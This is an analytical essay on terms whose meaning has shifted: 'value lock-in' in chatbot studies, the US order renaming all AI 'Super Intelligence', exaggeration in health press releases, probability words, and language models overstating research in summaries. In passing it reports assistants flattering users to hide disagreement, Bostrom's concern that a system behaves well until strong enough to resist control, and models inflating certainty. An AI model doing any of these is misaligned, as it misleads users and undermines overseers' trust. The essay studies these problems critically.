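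Strictly speaking, this result is about facts. The group can be wrong about the unknown number because it has a correct value, but there may be no correct answer to how much a society should value privacy. The model also leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people. Either could weaken the loop, though conversations could also strengthen it if people repeat what the AI told them.

The researchers also used a language model to simulate 100 people debating questions from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They used the same model to simulate an authority that summarized everyone's views and reported back to the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and gave them no new evidence, so their agreement is not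 very surprising.

Their data on real people come from WildChat, about 838,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT models through another website. If lock-in were under way, users' messages should cover a narrower range of ideas over time. On topics involving morality, politics or religion, the range narrowed among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the lock-in hypothesis better. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to narrowing after such switches, but only two were statistically significant.

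They call this early evidence and write that they do not know why the drops occurred. A narrower range of messages is also a weak sign of locked-in values, because people may have learned which questions a chatbot answers well. The paper's summary mentions the drops but not the opposite trend among GPT-3.5 users, so someone who reads only the summary would think the results are more consistent than they are.

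### An assistant that holds its user back

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modeled personal assistants that remember what their users used to value. In the model, values are positions in an abstract space, and the position that would best suit current conditions moves over time. Users learn from experience and move toward that position, but their assistants pull them back toward the earlier values the assistants remember.

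If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, a user ends up this far behind:

distance = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how fast the user learns from the world, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the user, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. With the paper's default values (*w* = 0.05, *α* = *λ* = 0.1), the user lags by 40 time steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

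The model also contains a "trust trap." People use an assistant as long as it seems to share their values, so a user with outdated values will remain content with an assistant whose values are also outdated. An assistant that flatters the user makes this worse by hiding any disagreement between them.

This model shows a delay, not permanent lock-in. The researchers describe strongly influenced users as trapped after a sudden change in conditions, but their simulation stopped 120 steps after the change. Under the paper's basic equations and default settings, these users would close half of the remaining gap about every 90 steps, compared with about every 30 for weakly influenced users. Once conditions settle, the assistant's picture of the user catches up and its influence disappears.

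In an extended version of the model, the world's position also depends on what people value, so assistants slow down society too. If institutions respond to people as fast as people respond to the world, and *α* again equals *λ*, the assistants reduce the pace of change from a half to a third of what outside forces alone would produce, but change continues. Tomašev and colleagues still cite MacAskill's book for "value lock-in" when they describe slow recovery. A reader who followed the citation could think the paper had found a mechanism for the lasting state MacAskill described.

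They also call the assistant's influence on its user "alignment strength", and acknowledge that this is not the usual meaning. Their theorem that more alignment strength always makes users worse off is therefore about influence. Someone who repeated the theorem without that definition could easily conclude that aligning AI is harmful.

The theorem also assumes that users benefit from keeping up with the world. The paper accepts that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral duty, and that in a country sliding into persecution, an assistant that slowed people down might do some good. It proposes an assistant that pulls less when its user is out of step with the times. But that assistant would need a way to judge which values suit the times, and whoever designed it would gain considerable influence.

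### Useful extension or distortion?

There is a reasonable case for using one phrase for both ideas. Finnveden and colleagues think values might stabilize by default and that a society could become more stable gradually, without a single moment of lock-in. Feedback between people and chatbots could be part of such a process. Researchers can also study this feedback now, whereas they can't experiment on a world government.

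Nobody has yet shown this connection. A chatbot that slows changes in its users' opinions meets none of the conditions for lock-in over millions of years. Its developers can change it, its users can leave, and rival companies offer other models. But "lock-in" suggests something irreversible, so a reader who learns that today's chatbots cause "value lock-in" may conclude that their effects are permanent. The studies of chatbots do not support that conclusion. This is a distortion even though each study defines its subject clearly enough.

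Businesspeople already use "lock-in" in a milder sense, to mean dependence on a supplier. A hospital that has built its records system around one company's model may find switching too expensive, but it could switch if it had to. Economists use the word more broadly for cases where an early accident makes one technology or institution hard to replace. Supplier lock-in could prolong Bender's problem, because a customer who cannot afford to leave a supplier may also have to keep an outdated model.

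The two meanings call for conflicting remedies, which is the most practical reason to keep them apart. The remedy for the problem Bender described is to train models on fresh text more often. In the loop described in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, fresh text from users contains what earlier models told them, so training on it could make the problem worse. If a regulator required companies to "prevent value lock-in" without saying which kind, a company could retrain its model every month and claim to have complied.

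## How superintelligence came to mean all AI in the US government

Unlike "value lock-in", "superintelligence" gained its second meaning by presidential order. Researchers had long used the word for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person. Since September 29, 2026, the order has required US government agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for everything they used to call artificial intelligence.

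### Why the threshold matters

In a 1965 essay, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

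Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word famous and defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". By this definition, a chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it is good only at chess.

Both halves of the definition matter to arguments about control. A machine that is superhuman only at chess cannot stop anyone from unplugging it, which would take skills such as persuasion or breaking into computers. A machine that is only slightly better than people at everything might still be manageable, because many people working together could check its plans. If it were far better than people, they might be unable to tell a good plan from a harmful one. Bostrom also warned that a system might behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to resist. If so, a system's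 good behavior before it becomes superintelligent is poor evidence of how it will behave afterward.

Not everyone accepts these arguments. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, thinks superintelligent machines would have no inherent desire to preserve themselves. But he and Bostrom are both talking about the same kind of machine.

The threshold is vague, since neither Good nor Bostrom explained how to measure it. The strongest AI systems of 2026 already outdo most experts at some intellectual work, so people can reasonably disagree about how close those systems are to the threshold, but clearly not every AI system has crossed it.

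### "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence

In 2025 large technology companies began to promise superintelligence to their customers. In July Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a letter offering "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He said it would help people reach their goals, be better friends and become who they wanted to be, often through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and touched only briefly on safety. Good had made keeping control of such a machine a condition, but Zuckerberg did not explain how anyone would control a machine that far surpassed its owner at everything.

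In November Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. He discussed the control problem and conceded that nobody had a reassuring answer. One of his examples was "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose illnesses better than doctors do. This is closer to Bostrom's chess program than to what Bostrom called superintelligence. Suleyman proposed confining a system to medicine because it should be easier to control, but calling it superintelligence widens the word to include systems that don't meet Bostrom's definition.

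Between these two announcements, on October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were among the first to sign. The statement described the companies' goal as systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, roughly Bostrom's meaning. Within four months, "superintelligence" had been used for both a consumer product and something that prominent scientists wanted to prohibit.

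Companies still use the older meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

### The executive order

President Trump proposed the new name at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% went to "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). "Superior intelligence" would have been just as flattering and, unlike "super intelligence", had no established technical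 meaning to displace. A week before Trump ordered US agencies to use the new name, Croxton (2026) had publicly pointed out, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that he was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art".

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log of how officials have applied the order on the small website Inside the Suits, quotes it as saying that the executive branch also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where the rule applies. Agencies must comply only as far as the law permits. They have no deadline for switching and need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts and grants.

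The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever technologies federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, with no threshold of ability. The legal definition, which Giella quotes, covers any machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". Under the same passage of the law, such systems take in information about their surroundings, automatically turn it into a model and use the model to arrive at options.

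### Is a spam filter a superintelligence?

A common kind of spam filter learns from messages that people have already sorted. Suppose that half of all messages are spam, and that the word "jackpot" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of other mail (invented figures). The chance that a message containing the word is spam is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98%

The filter then moves the message to the junk folder.

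The spam filter meets every part of the legal definition. It runs on a machine, and people gave it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It takes in messages, turns them into a table of word frequencies and uses the table to predict which messages are spam. It then moves those messages, which changes a virtual environment, the user's mailbox. The filter is therefore a Super Intelligence by Trump's definition, though it is far from one by Bostrom's, since it can do only one task and a person with enough time could do that task about as well.

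A lawyer might exclude a filter that follows only hand-written rules, because it builds no model from its input. But the definition clearly covers filters that learn, as well as programs that recommend films or predict when a machine will need repair. It was broad for good reason, since Congress used it in a 2020 law to coordinate federal AI research, and requiring a minimum level of intelligence would have hindered that work.

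Trump widened the word "superintelligence" (SI) to cover all AI. A superhuman machine would presumably still count as SI, but the systems his agencies use and write about are ordinary AI, so in practice the new meaning has replaced the old one. The US government similarly changed the meaning of Drexler's term "nanotechnology" by defining it in terms of size.

The difference in spelling does little to distinguish the two terms. Giella notes that people in the technology industry usually write "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's version is two capitalized words. Listeners can't hear that difference in a speech, and writers already ignore it. The summary above Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, uses the one-word form for the government's term.

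### The White House's reasons

The administration's main argument is that the old name understates what the technology can do. In passages of the order that Giella quotes, Trump says that today's "frontier systems", meaning the most advanced ones, do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve, they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". According to Stanciuc's summary, the accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) similarly says that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

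John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, which described the aim as getting machines to simulate intelligence. Some of what the best models now do is not well described as imitation. But "artificial" can also mean made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light.

The larger problem is that the reasons for the name concern frontier systems, while Trump's definition covers all AI. If the White House had wanted a grander name for only the most advanced models, it could have defined the term by what those models can do, and researchers would have argued about where to set the threshold. Trump has also drawn on the word's older association with danger, telling reporters in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

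### Two vocabularies in one government

On October 2, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's AI.gov website contained "AI" 45 times and did not contain "Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits. By October 29, the site's title was "SI.gov" and "AI" had disappeared from the page. The White House menu had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", but it still included one link labeled "AI.Gov".

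Other agencies were still mixing the terms in December. Giella found that the State Department called Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and six of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their names. Mixing the terms is harmless, and arguably helpful, because readers can see that they mean the same thing.

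Using "SI" consistently for all AI can mislead more than using it inconsistently. Inside the Suits reports that the White House fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". Anyone who knows only the research meaning could conclude that President Biden had policies specifically on superhuman machines. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a September 23 speech to the UN Security Council by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. He spoke about the benefits of further advances in SI and opposed new international bodies that might hold them back. A foreign diplomat could have heard him opposing an international regulator for AI in general, which is a common position, or opposing one for machines beyond human control, which is much more radical.

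Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. The change also creates a practical difficulty for companies and lawyers. Dickey expects them to see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI".

### California and Congress

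Governor Gavin Newsom of California, which has its own laws on frontier AI, signed an opposing order the next day. State agencies will keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government" (quoted in Giella). The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) described this as "declaring the obvious" and included a joke that super intelligence was clearly not coming from the White House. Newsom was scoring a political point, but his order keeps the state's vocabulary consistent with its laws.

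Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected on December 1. He promised that from the following year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it was referring to a frontier language model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu was the only politician in this dispute who insisted on the older meaning, in which the word implies a threshold.

Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy", and in October he promised to ban it from "all relevant documents". His order does not bind Congress, the states or the press.

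### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On the same day as the order, the White House announced an agreement with technology companies called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) makes clear that the two are separate documents, but some accounts confuse them. According to Stanciuc, Trump posted a page of the order online with his signature and those of six executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Company executives do not sign executive orders, so the page probably came from the Accord.

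*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Accord's text was still not on the White House website on October 5.

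Giella, who calls Clayton's group the Super Intelligence Task Force, reports that it recently issued guidance on AI compliance. In the government's vocabulary, the Accord's name refers only to an agreement about AI, but someone who saw the name alone might think the companies had agreed on how to control superhuman machines.

### What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

On September 23, six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described superintelligence as "one type of AI". In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged Congress to ban superintelligence. By then the government was using the word for every type of AI.

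The bill has its own definition, which is different again. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. They also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is how the three definitions treat four kinds of system:

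| System | Bostrom | Sanders and Casar | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns | No | No | Yes |
| Unbeatable chess program | No | No | Yes |
| System about as good as people at a broad range of tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| System far better than people at nearly everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on superintelligence as Bostrom defines it would stop a kind of machine before anyone builds it and leave existing products alone, but under Trump's definition it would outlaw spam filters, satellite image analysis and the software that helps radiologists read scans. An opponent could quote Sanders accurately, in the government's approved vocabulary, and make him sound as if he wanted to abolish most modern software.

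Sanders and Casar have also broadened the meaning of "superintelligence". The third system in the table is closer to what researchers usually call artificial general intelligence, and some people would say that the best models of 2026 already qualify. If they do, the bill would have a new federal agency supervise their destruction, and people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar can reply that a ban has to apply well below the point where people lose control, since afterwards it would be too late. That is a sensible reason for a lower limit, but readers can't tell from a headline about a superintelligence ban how low the limit is. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) does mention that the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which would affect companies much sooner.

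The confusion also works against Trump. On November 6 he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". As he uses the term, he was supporting the AI industry, but under Bostrom's definition he was endorsing, without conditions, the machine that the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted to prohibit.

So far the renaming has not changed what anyone may legally build. Trump's order does not change the statutes, and he could not alter the bill's scope by renaming AI because the bill has its own definition. There is also no sign that the new name has won or lost votes for the ban.

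### The definition due in November

The name could have legal consequences if Congress adopts it. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence, including any changes to the existing definition of AI.

There is no public sign that Kratsios delivered the proposal. Inside the Suits still listed it as due on November 8, and Giella's article of December 6 gives the borrowed definition as current and mentions no replacement. The proposal goes to the president first, so Kratsios may have submitted it without an announcement.

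The definition Congress chooses matters more than the name. If Congress replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and keeps the scope, the laws will work as before under a misleading label. If it makes the same replacement but sets a high threshold for what counts, laws written for all AI could stop applying to ordinary systems. Wiley's lawyers expect the changes to affect laws that authorize federal AI research and the government's work on technical standards, so a program to test hiring software, for example, might lose its legal basis. The safest course would be to keep "artificial intelligence" in the statutes and define superintelligence separately, but that would defeat the purpose of the order.

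### Has public understanding changed?

Nobody has published evidence that the public's understanding of superintelligence has changed since the order. The Truth Social poll measured which of two names Trump's followers preferred, and its respondents were self-selected. It included no questions about what superintelligence is or whether it exists. To detect a change, a pollster would need to have asked a representative sample those questions before the order and then ask them again afterward.

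There is a little evidence about usage outside government. The day after the order, Michael Dell, whose company sells computers for AI, titled a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". When Trump appeared on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in November, he said "SI", but his interviewer kept saying "AI". Elon Musk adopted the new term within three days, in a post about accounting tests, but he wrote it as "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as", evidently because he did not expect his readers to understand the term without help.

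## Press releases and probability words in controlled tests

Nobody can rerun the histories of superintelligence, nanotechnology and the twelve-year deadline to see what would have happened if officials or journalists had chosen their words more carefully. Routine science news is easier to study because universities issue hundreds of press releases a year and researchers can compare each one with the paper behind it. Researchers have also tested how people read probability words such as "very likely", and how often AI systems overstate the findings they summarize.

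### Where exaggeration in health news begins

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration. A release might give more direct advice than the paper, turn a correlation into a stronger causal claim, or apply a study of animals, cells or simulations to people.

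A seven-step scale ranked causal claims by strength. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is at the top. A release counted as exaggerated if it made a causal claim higher on the scale than any in its paper.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | News stories, when the release exaggerated | News stories, when it did not |
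|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, 92 stories followed an exaggerated press release and 169 followed an accurate one. Exaggeration appeared in 81% of the first group (about 75 stories) and 18% of the second (about 30), so roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

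The paper also gives this result as an odds ratio of 20, which is easy to misread as "20 times as likely". A story was about 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate if the release did. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds were 0.81/0.19 when the release exaggerated and 0.18/0.82 when it didn't.

The study shows a correlation between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news stories, but a journalist may also have arrived at the stronger claim by misreading the paper. This is less likely to be the usual explanation, since other research shows that science journalists rely heavily on press releases. Sumner and colleagues held scientists, rather than press officers, mostly responsible for exaggerated releases because scientists usually help to draft and approve them.

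### Does caution cost coverage?

The 2014 study provides no clear evidence that journalists are more likely to cover exaggerated press releases. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) repeated the comparison with 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. Releases with exaggerated advice were covered less often than the others (34% against 53%). Those with exaggerated causal claims were covered more often (66% against 49%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

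They then combined both sets of releases to study caveats, such as a warning that a correlation may have another explanation. Only about 15% of releases contained one. Of releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 63% led to news, compared with 47% of those without, though press officers may have felt free to add a caveat when they already expected a lot of interest. Journalists included a caveat in 46% of stories when the release had one and in 10% when it did not.

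The same research group later tried to replicate the first study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reported almost the same pattern for causal claims, with exaggeration in 82% of news stories after an exaggerated release and 16% after an accurate one. The link also held for claims that extended animal results to people, but it disappeared for advice, probably because of how the study defined exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to better health and the press officer added a warning not to eat too much, the researchers had to count the warning as exaggeration.

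Differences in coverage were again not significant, but in seven of the eight comparisons across the three studies, the exaggerated releases got somewhat more coverage. Bratton and colleagues also report a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The British studies were too small to rule out a moderate advantage. Restating their finding of "no evidence" that exaggeration attracts coverage as a finding that it doesn't is a certainty shift.

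### A randomized trial of press releases

Testing whether better press releases cause better news requires changing the releases. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues persuaded nine British press offices to send them health releases just before publication, then randomly assigned 312 releases to four groups.

In one group (64 releases), the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence, with "may" or "linked to" for correlations and direct causal language for experiments. In another (79), they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group (80) received both suggestions, and the control group (89) received only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each belonged to.

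| Share of news with | By assigned group | By what the release actually contained |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matches the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| A main claim that matches the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% against 10% | 20% against under 1% |

The first figure in each pair is for releases with the suggestion or feature, and the second is for releases without it. Of the three comparisons by assigned group, only the headline comparison was statistically significant.

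The assigned groups differed so little because their releases did. Many press offices had already written carefully before they received any suggestion, and others turned the suggestions down. In the end, 76% of release headlines matched the evidence in the groups with suggested wording, compared with 70% in the groups without. Suppose that a matching release really does raise the share of matching news headlines by 28 percentage points, from 32% to 60%. The expected difference between the groups is then only:

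(0.76 − 0.70) × 28 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The small effect is therefore consistent with releases strongly influencing news, but does not prove that they do. Comparing releases by their actual content loses the benefit of randomization, because press officers who write carefully may also choose different studies or deal with different journalists. The small gain in headlines also came entirely from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% matched. In the group that received only suggested wording, 49% matched, slightly below the control group's 52%. The trial was not designed to test the combination, so this difference may be due to chance.

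The share of releases that got coverage was 55% both with and without the suggested wording. This is reassuring for press officers, but the two groups' releases were so similar that a modest loss of coverage would have been hard to detect. When the releases were compared by their actual content, 66% of those with a statement about cause and effect got coverage, against 52% of the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if explicit caution put journalists off.

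### Did the first study change anything?

The press offices' good habits may have been new. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with releases from the first half of 2015, just after the original study had attracted wide attention. Among releases about correlational studies whose papers had not overstated the result, the share that overstated it fell from 28% to 13%.

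A before-and-after comparison can show that the rate changed and that a high rate is not inevitable, but not that the study caused the change. There was no comparison group of press offices that had not heard of the study, other people were criticizing health news at the time, and 2014 may have been a bad year. An earlier analysis had found a rate of 19% for 2011, which makes the fall look smaller.

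Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, which was not significant, but a fall of about that size is what the earlier results predict. Bratton and colleagues assumed that 70% of stories overstate after an overstated release and 15% after any other:

2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%

2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

Halving the errors in press releases would therefore remove only about a quarter of the errors in the news. Some errors also start in the papers. About 40% of the papers based on correlations already contained a causal claim, so a press officer who copies one faithfully will still mislead people.

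### What "serious possibility" meant in 1951

The press release studies treat "may" as the cautious word, but a reader can't tell from "may" whether the chance is 5% or 60%. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, ran into this problem in March 1951. He and his colleagues had told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he had thought the odds were much lower.

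Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had in mind. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. Because they had understood the phrase so differently, even a reader who copied it exactly could not have known what the analysts believed.

Kent's solution was calibrated language, in which each phrase has a fixed numerical range:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
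| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

The scale has gaps; for example, it has no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", objected more fundamentally that numbers give false precision to judgments about other people's secrets. He replied that phrases like "distinctly possible" also suggest odds, but let the writer avoid stating them. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that intelligence staff generally agreed about "probable" but disagreed considerably about other terms. Kent did not win the argument at the time, though American intelligence agencies later adopted an official scale.

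### How people read "very likely"

The IPCC, the climate panel, also has a scale, on which "likely" means a chance of more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90% and "virtually certain" more than 99%. When the IPCC reported in 2018 that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, it meant odds of at least two to one. The ranges overlap, since anything very likely is also likely, and they differ from other organizations' ranges. An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale, which uses 5 to 20%, but not on the IPCC's, where the limit is 10%.

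Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. The answers differed significantly from the meanings in the panel's official scale, even when people had the scale available.

In later work, Budescu's team gave people eight such sentences, including one that said heat waves would very likely become more frequent. One group could click a link to the scale, and the other saw the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that average agreement with the official meaning was 27% with the link and 40% with the numbers in the text. People opened the link only about one time in eight.

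In 25 samples from 24 countries, Budescu, Por and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). An official who reads "very likely" as 70% will think there is a 30% chance that the forecast is wrong, when the panel meant less than 10%. This is a certainty shift toward doubt, the reverse of what usually happens in health news. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the official meanings than British readers' were.

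Wintle and colleagues tested four formats on 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two share the 10 points from 5 to 15, and together they cover the 19 points from 1 to 20:

10 / 19 ≈ 53%

Average agreement was 66% when the numbers were in brackets beside the words, compared with 32% without any numbers. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference. A table at the back of a report is therefore of little use.

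These experiments were a fairly easy test, because people could see the numbers while they answered. Their answers still fell far short of full agreement with the definitions, which suggests that readers partly trust their own idea of the word, or of the subject, over the definition. Reports could print only numbers, but some readers prefer words. In advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) recommended keeping both and letting authors give a narrower range where the evidence allows it, such as "likely (65–75%)". Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) noted in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that many other organizations have adopted a scale, but only a few of the scales have been tested empirically.

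### When an AI system writes the summary

Many people now get research summaries from chatbots instead of journalists. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if, unlike the original, it described a result as true of a whole category, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

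One original text reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide, with or without certain other treatments, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo "through 26 weeks" in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary left out the comparison, the dose and the time limit, and a doctor reading it could conclude that the drug was safe, which the original had not stated.

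When asked simply to summarize medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 raised the share of overgeneralized conclusions by 69 percentage points, ChatGPT-4o by 45, DeepSeek by 26 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 20. Most models did worse when asked to avoid inaccuracies, with increases of 73 points for LLaMA 3.3, 67 for DeepSeek and 60 for ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, and its increase fell from 11 points to 4.

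The paper's abstract says that most models overgeneralized even when prompted for accuracy, and gives a range of 26 to 73% for three of them, but the 26% came from DeepSeek with the simple request. The abstract also says that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalizations, but the underlying figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The human summaries came from a service in which medical experts write for other experts, so the comparison does not show that chatbots overgeneralize more than newspapers do.

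Some of the changes are also harmless. Changing "coffee did not result in more" irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them counts as overgeneralization, but many readers would draw the same conclusion from either version. The rates therefore measure how often the wording became broader, and only some of those changes are distortion as defined here.

Newer models still have the problem, but they sometimes weaken claims as well as strengthen them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as news. Another model, which had agreed with the average human judgment better than a typical person did in a test, judged whether the certainty had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 made claims stronger more often than weaker, but GPT-5.4 made them stronger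 in only 15% of cases and weaker about twice as often. The paper's overall conclusion is still that models tend to inflate certainty.

Errors can also build up, as they did in the chain experiments with people. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports, and it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

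Findings conflict on whether lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, reduces distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering it greatly reduced overgeneralization, while Belem and colleagues found that setting it to zero made distortion worse. A set of instructions that included preserving the original certainty cut distortion in the news task from 64% to 42%, averaged over five models. This helped more than the general request for accuracy in the 2025 study, perhaps because it specified what to preserve.

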